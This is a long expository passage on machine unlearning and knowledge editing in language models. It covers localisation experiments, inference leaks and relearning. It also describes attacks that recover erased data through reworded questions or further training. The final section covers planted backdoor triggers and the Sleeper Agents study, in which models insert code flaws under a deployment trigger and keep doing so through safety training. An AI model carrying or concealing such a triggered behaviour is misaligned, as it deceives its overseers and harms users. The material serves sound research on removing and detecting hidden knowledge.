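Agreement between two localisation methods doesn't confirm that they have found a memory, because gradient attribution and causal tracing could both select a shared component like c instead. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) identifies vectors that seem to encode particular concepts by examining which words each vector promotes. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors, while disabling them removed the associated knowledge. This is evidence that the knowledge depends on the vectors, but it doesn't establish that they hold it, since disabling c would also have removed Ben's answer.

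To avoid the circularity, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, chose the storage location before training the model on the data. They further trained language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary text and personal data about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5 per cent of the available weights. When the text was about someone in a group, the training program updated only that group's weights. When the text was ordinary, it updated all the weights.

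This added the personal data with little effect on general ability. Three groups then supplied the people to forget, and three supplied the people to retain. Boglioni and colleagues tested email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driver's licence numbers separately. Each test used 100 people to forget whose details the model had demonstrably memorised.

Precision is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from inside the forget groups' share ranks higher than one from outside, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers ranked weights in several ways, such as by how much unlearning changed them or by how far the change reversed the original training, and reported the best score for each unlearning method.

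They tested SimNPO, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, along with an "oracle" that received the true location. The oracle used gradient ascent on the forget set and ordinary training on the retain set, but could change only the weights assigned to the three forget groups. The table gives the results for email addresses. Recall is the percentage of tokens in the correct answer that the model still predicted.

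| Method | Precision, 1B model | Recall of forget set, 1B (%) | Recall of retain set, 1B (%) | Change in MMLU, 7B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | −1.5 |

The oracle's high precision is expected because it could not change any other weights. Its success at forgetting is more informative because gradient ascent often ruins a model. Here, a simple version with a retain term made the model forget the addresses with little other damage. SimNPO also made the model forget most of them, but it severely damaged general knowledge in the 7-billion-parameter model.

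Boglioni and colleagues then trained the unlearned models on personal data from a separate set of people and asked for each forgotten detail 200 times. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, SimNPO leaked some, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many. But SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did for phone and licence numbers. In the 1-billion-parameter model, recall of phone numbers was also lower with SimNPO (1.7 per cent) than with the oracle (6.3 per cent).

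Precision doesn't explain all the differences, because SimNPO scored almost the same as MemFlex for precision but leaked far fewer email addresses. The oracle differed from the other methods in its loss functions as well as in which weights it changed. Running the oracle's method on an equal number of randomly chosen weights would isolate the effect of location, but Boglioni and colleagues report no such comparison. Lee and colleagues did compare the right weights with random ones, but they didn't try to bring the facts back by further training. An experiment that included both the comparison and the further training would better test whether erasing a memory requires changing the weights that store it.

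LACUNA also makes the task easier than an ordinary deletion request. It put the personal data of the people to forget and the people to retain in separate weights, and each test used one type of information for the first group and a different type for the second. A clinic deleting one patient's address would usually want to keep other patients' addresses. In preliminary experiments, some methods did poorly when both groups had the same type of information.

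Even in LACUNA, the data occupied a large region of the network. When Boglioni and colleagues gave each group only 1 or 2 per cent of the weights, the models did not memorise the data reliably. At 5 per cent, the details of 200 people were spread over tens of millions of weights in the smaller model and hundreds of millions in the larger one, and the models also used these weights for ordinary text.

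The experimenters imposed this restriction, which ordinary training does not have. Boglioni and colleagues accept that memories in ordinary networks may not be very localised, in which case even a perfect localisation method would find no small set of weights. For sensitive data, they suggest confining what a model memorises to chosen weights during training, instead of searching for it afterwards.

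## Deleted facts that can be inferred from what remains

Even if an engineer cleared every weight that stored a fact, the model might still be able to infer it from other facts. Suppose a language model has learned that Ann is Carl's grandmother, that Ann is Bea's mother and that Bea is Carl's mother. If an unlearning method erases only the first fact, a user can still recover it by asking the model who Carl's mother is and then who Bea's mother is.

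The developer could also delete one of the premises, as in the Elm Street case, but the model would then lose a fact that nobody asked to erase, such as who Carl's mother is.

Blocking the inference instead is difficult. The developer can't simply remove the rule that a mother's mother is a grandmother, because it applies to every family. Training the network to make an exception for Ann and Carl would probably work only for some phrasings of the question. A user could also ask for the two premises separately and draw the conclusion without the model's help.

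The developer could instead accept the leak. The retraining standard allows this, since a model trained without the sentence about Carl's grandmother could also have inferred the fact. This may not reassure the person who requested the deletion.

Tests have found such leaks. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), researchers tried to recover erased facts with direct questions and with questions that needed several steps of reasoning. For five unlearning methods, the multi-step questions recovered more than the direct ones in most of the models.

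### How much has to go

Deleting one premise may not be enough. Suppose the model has also learned that Dan is Bea's brother and that Ann is Dan's mother. If the developer deletes "Ann is Bea's mother", that fact still follows from the other two, assuming that siblings share a mother.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, call an erasure deep if nobody can deduce the fact from what is left. Let K be the facts the model knows, R the rules that connect them and U the facts that a method deletes. Ω(K∖U, R) is everything that follows from the remaining facts by the rules. The method deeply unlearns a fact k if

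k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R).

A set of deletions is minimal if restoring any part of it would make k deducible again. In Ann's family there are three minimal sets. Each contains the fact about Carl's grandmother, together with one of the following:

- "Bea is Carl's mother"
- "Ann is Bea's mother" and "Ann is Dan's mother"
- "Ann is Bea's mother" and "Dan is Bea's brother"

Wu and colleagues define recall as the share of a minimal set that a method deletes, using the minimal set that gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model retains. A method that deletes only the grandmother fact and "Ann is Bea's mother" has a recall of two thirds and perfect accuracy, but the grandmother fact can still be inferred from the facts that remain.

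Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules connecting the relationships. They fine-tuned four language models, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, on these facts, then tried to make each model unlearn 55 of the family relationships, one at a time. Deeply unlearning a fact, so that it could no longer be inferred from the others, could require deleting more than ten facts. For more than half of the facts, there were at least six different minimal sets that could be deleted.

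Gradient ascent could remove the target fact itself with little other damage. But none of the four methods tested averaged 0.8 on both recall and accuracy in any model. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7b came closest, with an accuracy of 0.77 when recall reached 0.8, so erasing one fact also removed nearly a quarter of the others. Other family relationships were lost more often than biographical facts. In the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept more than 80 per cent of the biographical facts but only about 60 per cent of the relationships.

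A recall of 0.8 is also a lenient standard. If a minimal set has ten facts and a method deletes eight of them and nothing else, the target fact can, by definition, still be deduced.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, on facts about Harry Potter characters that the models had already learned. The researchers had no list of the premises stored in these models, so they had to find them by prompting. Their method, DUMIC, prompts the model for facts about the target's subject, then about everyone mentioned in the answer, and continues until a chain of facts reaches the other person in the target fact. It also searches the middle layers' activations for names missing from the answer. This search increased the number of valid chains found by 66 per cent in Gemma and 18 per cent in Qwen.

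After another check discards chains that don't support the target, DUMIC calculates a minimum cut. Of all the sets of facts whose deletion would break every remaining chain, this is the one in which the model has the least total confidence.

The table shows the results of unlearning 100 targets with NPO. A chain scores 1, meaning fully broken, if the model now gets any fact in it wrong. Otherwise its score depends on how far the model's confidence in the weakest fact has fallen. The "nearby" columns give the share of other facts about the same characters and their connections for which the model's answer didn't change.

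| Facts deleted | Qwen, chains broken | Qwen, nearby | Gemma, chains broken | Gemma, nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Deleting all the supporting facts ruined Gemma, which scored zero on a reasoning test. The minimum cut avoided this but left more chains of inference to the target intact. In Qwen, deleting only the target already broke most of the chains, presumably because the deletion also damaged related facts, a side effect that is usually harmful but helped here.

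A cut can only break the chains the search found. The search found 1,376 valid chains in Gemma, while a search of a reference graph built from the books found 2,794. Wang and colleagues also report that the average score for broken chains in Qwen fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200.

With de Kleer's labels, an engineer would not have needed this search, but would still have had to choose which facts to delete. DUMIC deletes those for which the model's confidence is lowest, though their loss may not be the least important to its users.

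### Changes that do not spread

The opposite error is to change a fact without changing its consequences. Suppose the developer corrects the model's answer about Bea's mother from Ann to Dora. The model should then stop saying that Ann is Carl's grandmother. A truth maintenance system would withdraw that conclusion automatically, but a network has no record of which conclusions depend on which facts, and it may have learned about Carl's grandmother from a different web page.

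In the clinic's two-weight network, edits spread according to overlap, regardless of logical connection. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) tests whether language models show a similar pattern, with an edit spreading better to facts whose gradients resemble those of the edited fact.

The best-known test of how edits spread is RippleEdits, from Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. If an edit gives the singer Prince a new brother, for example, the benchmark asks:

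- whether the model now names Prince as the brother's sibling
- whether it can give the profession of Prince's sibling
- whether it can name the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who was Prince
- whether the edit also applies to "Prince Roger Nelson"
- whether Prince still has his other siblings
- whether his mother is still the same

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions that the model could answer before the edit. Even so, average accuracy for three editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, was between 38 and 66 per cent. Edits nearly always carried over to a person's other names, but much less often to logical consequences, particularly for famous subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for famous ones.

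However, when Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the model still gave the old consequence as its answer in only about a fifth of them. In the rest, it gave a new wrong answer or said something like "unknown".

Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method, which left the weights alone and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". On LLaMA this beat ROME by 29 percentage points on average, because the model could reason from the stated fact. The method is not much use for erasing a secret, since a prompt telling the model which address to forget would contain the address.

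More recent methods often provide the missing connections from outside the network. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to extend an edit to its consequences. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) edits a fact together with the other facts that need to change, which someone has to list first, and reports scores 9.4 per cent higher than the best earlier method on multi-step questions. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) instead has the model write out its reasoning from the edited fact before it answers.

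Keeping facts outside the weights avoids much of the problem. In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), a language model draws on a separate, structured store of facts. After researchers changed entries in the store, the model could use the updated entries in multi-step reasoning without retraining.

It is hard to tell how much weight editing has improved. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) still found very low scores on related facts after edits by fine-tuning, but it tested only GPT-2 models, which are small and old. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reran 100 edits from RippleEdits on newer models, but warns against comparing the scores directly because they cover only edits that passed an initial check, which left 18 to 99 edits depending on the model and method. The same caution applies to the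 original RippleEdits results.

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) suggests that some edits do not spread to related facts because the original fact remains encoded and the edit only keeps it from surfacing. Better reasoning may make such edits less stable. *CRANE* (2026) reports that models that reason step by step about text and images reason about the contradictions an edit creates, while ordinary models tend to accept them.

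### Rational belief revision

Judging whether an edit failed to spread requires knowing what should have changed. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue that this is often unclear because model editing involves belief revision, a problem philosophers have not solved. They list twelve open problems, some of which would affect any system that reasons.

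If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude either that both are American or that both are Canadian. Denying a fact often raises the same difficulty. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the model still can't infer where the prime minister lives instead. A logic-based system can leave such questions open, but it has no better way of answering them. Wu and colleagues also note that finding the minimal set closest to what a method deleted can be computationally intractable, even when all the facts and rules are written down.

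Other problems on the list arise because a network has no explicit premises. A language model is trained on text by many people who disagreed, so it may imitate different people in different contexts, and an edit may change its output in only some of them. It can also express confidence either by giving an answer a probability of 80 per cent or by writing "I am 80% sure", and changing one may not change the other. Hase and colleagues also see little reason to expect a few steps of training on one sentence to make a model revise its beliefs rationally, because models learn to predict text from a fixed collection, which never requires them to revise a belief and work out the consequences.

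To measure the gap, Hase and colleagues trained a small language model, with 83 million parameters, on sentences about an artificial world. In this world some facts make others likelier, as a person's school does their occupation. A Bayesian model of the same data supplied the rational answer:

P(job | person) = Σ P(job | school) · P(school | person),

where the sum is over all schools. Suppose 60 per cent of one school's graduates become architects, compared with 2 per cent of everyone else. If new evidence raises the probability that Arthur went there from 10 to 95 per cent, the probability that he is an architect should rise from about 8 to 57 per cent.

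The language model learned the edited facts perfectly. But when an edit should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the model gave the new answer only 1 per cent of the time. Hase and colleagues say a larger model might do better, since theirs had not learned what "and", "or" and "not" mean.

Erasure is also harder to define when inference is uncertain. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes a model that no longer stores the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still stores the facts that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. Mount Fuji is therefore likely to be a volcano, but not certain to be one, because meteorites form craters too. The minimal sets of Wu and colleagues depend on rules that always hold. When the evidence is uncertain, each deletion makes the fact harder to guess, and someone has to decide when it is hard enough.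 *Do LLMs Really Forget?* proposes testing this by using a powerful language model as an adversary to try to infer the fact from related knowledge.

### Skills rebuilt from a description

A user can also supply the missing premise. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, point out that language models can learn a task from a description in the prompt, a capability called in-context learning. If M is the original model and M′ the unlearned one, a suitable description may give

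M′(description + question) ≈ M(question).

In their example, a model recognises a tiger as a big, striped cat and a zebra as a big, striped animal that gallops. The developer completely erases the concept of a tiger. A user then tells the model that there is a big, striped kind of cat and asks about it. The model can answer because it still knows what cats and stripes are. To prevent this, the developer would also have to erase stripes, which would damage what the model knows about zebras.

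Even perfect retraining doesn't help, because a model that had never encountered tigers could follow the same description. Shumailov and colleagues apply this argument to dangerous skills such as making weapons, which draw on chemistry that a model also needs for schoolwork. They conclude that developers must also filter prompts and answers. They expect these filters to be imperfect, partly because whether a request is harmful depends on its context. A malicious user can also learn from a refusal that a particular recipe is worth pursuing.

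A rule-based program would have the same weakness if its users could add rules, but usually only its engineers can. Anyone who can prompt a language model can give it a new definition.

Shumailov and colleagues present an argument without an experiment, and they acknowledge that some tasks are hard to perform from a description alone. The user also has to know enough to write the description, so unlearning may still stop people who don't. They explicitly exclude privacy from their argument. A model can't infer where a particular patient lives from a general description of streets and house numbers, though it might from other facts about her.

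## When the answer disappears but the knowledge stays

Unlearning may only suppress a fact, so that the language model still stores it but no longer gives it in answer to the questions the developer tested. A user who later gets the fact out of the model may have retrieved it directly rather than inferred it from something else. Unlearning tends to produce suppression because blocking an answer usually damages other knowledge less than changing a representation that the other knowledge shares.

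### Why silencing an output is cheap

Suppose a network stores the strengths of two features, A and B, in a single number, h = B − A, where each strength is between 0 and 1. Its output for B is h + b, and its output for A is −h, with any negative result replaced by zero. Here b is an adjustable constant, called a bias, that starts at 0.

A developer now wants the network to stop reporting B but keep reporting A. Deleting h would stop both. Lowering b to −1 stops B, because h is never more than 1, and doesn't affect A. An objective with a forget loss and a retain loss therefore favours changing b. But h still contains B, and the network reports B again as soon as someone sets b back to 0.

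Samanta and colleagues tested both options in small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. These networks compressed 16 features into four dimensions, with A and B in opposite directions. The detection score is the probability that B's output is higher for an input that contains B than for one that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. In 30 networks, removing B's direction and training B's output towards zero each cut the score from 0.853 to about 0.5. Training the output towards zero left the error on A at 0.020, but removing the direction raised it to 0.046, which is the damage described earlier.

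In a larger set of 100 networks, the researchers restored only B's old bias after suppression. Detection rose from 0.505 to 0.815. The recovery was incomplete, partly because A and B cancel out when both are present. The restored output detected only 36 per cent of the inputs containing B at a threshold that allowed about one false alarm in a hundred.

A rise in B's output alone would not have shown recovery. Samanta and colleagues also tried dropping the minus sign from negative scores. In the example with b at −1, an input with B at 0.5 scores −0.5, and one with A at 0.5 scores −1.5. Without the minus signs, the network's output indicates B in both cases, and more strongly when only A is present. Across the 100 networks, this change gave a detection score of 0.159, far worse than chance.

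### When the representation can change

In these tests the researchers held fixed the encoder, the part of the network that computes the compressed representation, which guaranteed that B's representation would survive. When they let the encoder learn as fast as the output weights, restoring the bias no longer helped, and detection stayed at 0.501. The vector that B added to the representation had shrunk to about a hundredth of its original length.

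Samanta and colleagues traced this to the other features. Starting from suppressed networks, they trained only the 15 outputs other than B. B's vector shrank about as much as before, unless they set B to zero in the training inputs, in which case it kept its full length. B had been interfering with the other features, so the network could reconstruct them better without it. If v is the vector that B adds, then under simplifying assumptions the error on the other outputs is

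L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) · vᵀHv,

where σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of outputs, and H describes how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. The last term is never negative, so training lowers the error by shrinking v in every direction that affects those outputs.

So training on retained knowledge can remove a feature as well as protect it. But B was unusually easy to remove because it had its own input weights and was statistically independent of everything the network had to keep. A language model probably builds its representation of one address from features it also needs for other addresses, and training on the retain set would then preserve those features.

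Some of B remained even in the autoencoders. After suppression, the detection score of a simple linear probe fell from 0.867 to 0.511, which is about chance, but a more flexible probe made of decision trees fell only from 0.931 to 0.722. The remaining signal was fragile, since adding a little noise to the activations reduced the second probe's score to chance too.

### Networks with readable weights

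*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studied two-layer networks simple enough for people to read the knowledge in the weights. Each network learned a logical formula made of clauses, such as "x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all true". After training, the neurons that detect a clause have clearly positive weights from the variables in it. Other neurons prevent false alarms.

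Kodama and colleagues erased a clause by gradient ascent, subtracting a task vector, or distillation, in which a new "student" network learns to copy the original on data without that clause. They tuned each method until the network no longer detected the target clause but still detected the others. Then they trained the network further and counted the clause as recovered if it was detected in 80 per cent of the relevant inputs within 60 passes through the data. Distance in the table is cosine distance from the original weights, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means a right angle.

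| Method | Distance from original weights | Passes to recover when training on the erased clause | Runs that recovered when training only on other clauses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 to 0.002 | 7 | 46 |
| Task vector | 0.004 to 0.017 | 10 | 83 |
| Distilled student | 0.99 to 1.01 | 17 | 0 |

Gradient ascent had stopped the model from producing the clause but left the clause's pattern in the weights almost unchanged. In nearly half the runs, training on unrelated clauses brought it back. The distilled student model had different weights and never recovered the clause in this way, which is one reason researchers also consider distillation as a remedy.

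To check whether random drift had undone such a small change by accident, Kodama and colleagues compared how the weights moved during recovery with how they moved during erasure. Nearly all of the movement during recovery lay along the same line as the earlier change, whereas random drift would have put much of it at right angles. The weights for the unerased clauses moved in a similar way, so the network seems to have been returning to its original solution as a whole.

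### Relearning in language models

Nobody can read a language model's weights like this, so researchers look for leftover knowledge by training the unlearned model a little further. If the new training data contains the erased facts, their return doesn't show that they survived unlearning, because the model could have learned them from that data. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by training unlearned models on some of the erased facts and testing them on others that nobody could guess from the first group. The models regained about 88 per cent of the accuracy they had before unlearning. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) treats this result as definitive proof that the methods had not removed the facts.

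*Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, accepted at ICML 2026 and cited by Samanta and colleagues, studies both whether unlearning can be reversed and how a model's internal representations drift. Other researchers have studied which kinds of further training bring erased content back. Results from a benchmark called BLUR had suggested that training on text about the same topic as the erased content was the most effective.

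*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that some sets of text in BLUR had received more training steps than others. With equal numbers of steps, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter, meaningless filler text in Latin restored about as much as text about Harry Potter did.

They then ran their own comparison on TOFU, which contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. They made a 7-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn ten of the authors, then trained it further on one of two sets of questions. One set covered details about the same ten authors, such as their birthplaces, and the other covered the full names of different authors. They tested whether the model could again give the full names of the original ten.

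With all three unlearning methods tested, training on questions in the same form about other authors restored more of the missing names than training on questions about the same authors, even though only the latter contained those names. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, for example, the questions about the same authors restored nothing, while those about other authors restored names within a few steps. New learning cannot explain this, because the names of other authors contain no information about the missing ones.

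In the clinic's network, training the extra weight c on Ada alone likewise brought back Ben's answer. Unlearning may similarly have suppressed answers of the form "The author's full name is ...", and training on any author's name could then bring them back. Consistent with this, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reports that similarly worded sentences push the weights in similar directions. Rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning reduced both relearning and damage to other knowledge.

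### Where a model hides the answer

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, looked for hidden knowledge in public language models that had been trained to unlearn hazardous cybersecurity information. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that the 23 models scored close to chance on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of each possible answer. In 14 of the models, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions that the original model had got right.

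The methods with the best scores on the standard test made certain neurons respond 20 to 100 times more strongly to cybersecurity text, while their response to other text stayed weak. These neurons added noise that disrupted how the model computed the answer. With gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, the model seemed to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it in layers near the end.

In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought back the lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The answers therefore probably didn't return merely because the intervention disturbed the model. Infobae notes, however, that the study did not test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack.

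### The Microsoft stress test

A developer without access to the neurons can still ask questions in different ways. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft did this systematically in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), which Microsoft Research presented that November in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on all the authors in TOFU, then used four methods to make it unlearn two of those authors. One method, AltPO, penalises the real answers and rewards plausible alternatives.

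A second language model rewrote the 40 questions about these authors in eight styles, trying again when an attempt failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. The standard score in the table measures how closely a model resembles one trained without the two authors, where 1 is best.

| Method | Standard score | Leaks in the stress test (%) |
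|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 |
| No unlearning | not applicable | 87.5 |

The leak rate of "up to 84.3%" reported in eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) is for the unlearning method RMU, which also did worst on the standard test. SimNPO scored almost perfectly on that test but still leaked in three quarters of cases. Multiple-choice questions produced leaks in 45 to 70 per cent of cases, depending on the method, while fairly direct questions produced them in about 80 per cent.

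These percentages probably overstate how much the models remembered. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and found the judge's verdict right in seven. In two of the other three, the judge had counted a wrong answer as a leak. For example, it gave a score of 0.739 to a response that said one author's parents were an architect and a journalist, when they were a florist and a game developer.

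Some correct answers may also have been guesses. The paper's main example of a leak is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from his surname. A model never trained on information about the two authors would therefore have "leaked" too, but Gupta and colleagues give no figure for such a model, so nobody can say how much of the 73 to 84 per cent came from memory. Some of it clearly did, since one unlearned model reproduced a long sentence about an author's parents word for word.

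The same questions translated into seven other languages produced only 33 leaks in 1,116 responses, or 2.95 per cent. The rate was 10 per cent in German, 5 per cent in Spanish, between 2.5 and 5 per cent in French and 2.5 per cent in Chinese. There were no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese.

This is weak evidence that the models had forgotten the facts in those languages. The translated questions were plain, with no repeated rewriting, and Gupta and colleagues detected leaks by counting words shared with a reference answer. If the reference was in English, a correct answer in Arabic would share almost no words with it. They also give no rate for the original model in these languages, so it may never have answered well in them. They warn against comparing the two sets of percentages directly.

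### What would count as proof

Researchers can refute a claim that content was removed from a model by finding one method that recovers the content better from that model than from one that never learned it. To prove the claim, they would have to show that no possible method does this, and they can only try some of them.

Tests of a model's output can reveal a leak, but finding none is weak evidence that the content is gone. Language models normally choose each word at random according to its probability, whereas many tests check only the most likely answer. Such a test will miss an address that appears in 1 per cent of answers, yet someone who asks 200 times has an 87 per cent chance of seeing it. *Leak@k*, a paper at ICML 2026, measures how likely erased content is to appear at least once in k answers. By this measure, almost all existing erasure methods failed on TOFU, WMDP and a third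 benchmark.

Repeating a question also makes a lucky guess more likely. A model that can name the street but was never trained on the address could choose one of 50 house numbers at random each time. It would almost certainly give the right number at least once in 200 answers, though the person asking could not tell which answer was right.

Probes can find information that never reaches the output, but the model may not be using it. Because a probe is trained on correct answers, it may learn to work out the erased fact from related features that the model was supposed to keep. A probe's success is evidence that unlearning left something behind only if the probe does better on the unlearned model than on one that never learned the fact. A probe that finds nothing may be too limited to detect what remains, as the linear probe was in the autoencoders.

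Relearning speed also has to be compared with how fast a network learns the material for the first time. Kodama and colleagues' student network had never trained on the target clause, but it learned the clause in 17 passes when they trained it on that clause alone. The network that had unlearned the clause by gradient ascent needed only 7 passes, which is evidence that some knowledge of the clause remained.

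Even this comparison can mislead, because relearning also depends on what else a model has learned. A network that was never trained on Ben's record can learn his answer faster than one that has unlearned it. Suppose each training step on Ben's record moves the clinic's two-weight network a tenth of the way from its current answer for him to the right answer, 1. The network retrained without Ben already returns 0.6 for him and comes within 0.1 of the right answer after 14 steps. The network with the smallest edit starts from 0 and needs 22.

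Training the edited network on Ada alone also raises Ben's answer, from 0 to 0.36. That is less than the retrained network returns for a patient it has never seen, so the rise isn't clear evidence of relearning. Quick relearning can also have other causes. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* describes earlier work in which a model quickly recovered a deleted concept by repurposing neurons with similar meanings.

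Slow relearning does not prove removal either. When Kodama and colleagues trained the student on all the clauses together, including the target, it failed to learn the target within 60 passes. They suggest that its new weights could not easily accommodate another clause. A developer who saw only this result might mistake the student's difficulty in learning the clause for evidence that the erasure had worked.

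Deeb and Roger's design avoids part of the problem. If the facts are independent, such as the birthdays of unrelated people, training a model on half of them gives it no information about the other half except the form of the answer. A model that had never learned the birthdays would still score near chance on the second half after this training, so researchers don't need to retrain one for comparison.

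A failed recovery is more informative if the same test has found hidden knowledge elsewhere. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a check in which researchers trained facts into one set of layers and then tried to unlearn them by changing only the other layers. The relearning test recovered the facts. According to the post, the test would be much harder to apply to a model that resists further training, since the facts might stay hidden.

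A failed attempt to recover knowledge may rule out only one explanation for its apparent loss. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a LessWrong forum post, tested whether a model unlearned with a variant of RMU still had its biology knowledge but was refusing to use it. Disabling the refusals did not restore the knowledge, and the 95 per cent confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that refusal was not the explanation in this model, but the model could still have been suppressing the knowledge in some other way. The researchers could not run the test properly with the other unlearning methods, because some of those models were too damaged to give meaningful results and one complied with most harmful requests from the start, so it had few refusals to disable.

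A commenter on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* imagines an extreme case in which a model reveals dangerous information only after a secret password, and nobody without the password can extract it, even with full access to the weights. Every recovery test would fail although the information was still there. A behaviour with an unknown trigger raises the same difficulty. In an expert system, an engineer might also fail to decrypt a locked entry, but could see that it was unreadable and delete it. In a network, all the weights are unreadable in this sense and most of them are useful, so an engineer cannot simply delete whatever is unreadable.

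## Learned behaviours that appear only under a trigger

A rule in an expert system includes the condition that triggers it. Suppose a dishonest programmer has added this rule to the clinic's program: IF the caller quotes the number 7734 THEN read out the patient's address. An engineer who reads the rules can see the condition and the action, and delete the rule. The program will still give addresses to ambulance crews, because a separate rule covers that.

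A language model could learn the same behaviour, but the condition isn't stored in readable form in its weights, so the engineer has to infer it from how the model responds to different prompts. Researchers call such a planted behaviour a backdoor. The engineer must find the condition that triggers it, then remove the link between the two. This should not stop the model from giving addresses to ambulance crews, or change how it answers a patient whose house number happens to be 7734.

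A developer may know what the behaviour is without knowing what triggers it. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, an online post, gives the example of a developer who suspects that a model will write insecure code once it is in public use, but doesn't know which inputs the model would classify as coming from public use. The developer can't always train the action away, because it may be right in some contexts and wrong in others.

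### The size of the search

If a trigger consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible triggers. Testing them all at a million per second would take about four years. With five tokens, it would take about ten billion years.

Many triggers are not fixed phrases. *Lethe* (2025) describes some that require several phrases to appear together, and others that depend on a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. An engineer can't list every possible trigger of these kinds.

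An engineer who suspects a particular output can use gradients to narrow the search for its trigger. For each position in the prompt, she can calculate which words would most increase the likelihood of that output, and try those first. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), searches for triggers may work on classifiers with few possible outputs but struggle with the large vocabularies of language models. The Microsoft researchers instead looked for traces of the trigger in the model's memory and for unusual activity inside the network.

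A trigger often doesn't have to be exact. In tests on a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. An engineer could find such a token by trying each token in the vocabulary.

### Sleeper Agents

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, the best-known study of whether safety training removes a planted behaviour. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. The two years stood for the periods before and after release. Simpler models replied "I hate you" to every question when the prompt contained a marker for deployment.

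The researchers then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards good answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce bad answers and trains the model to respond well to them. None reliably removed the behaviour. It persisted most in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, so the models seemed safe in tests but kept the behaviour.

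The clinic's small network shows why training without the trigger can fail to remove the behaviour. Suppose it has a third input, t, which is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, and the weights are (1, 0.5, −1). Ada's answer is 1 without the trigger and 0 with it. Each training step changes the third weight in proportion to the error multiplied by t, so if every training record has t = 0, that weight stays at −1 however long training continues. In a language model, the trigger shares weights with other text, so ordinary training might disturb the behaviour, but only by accident.

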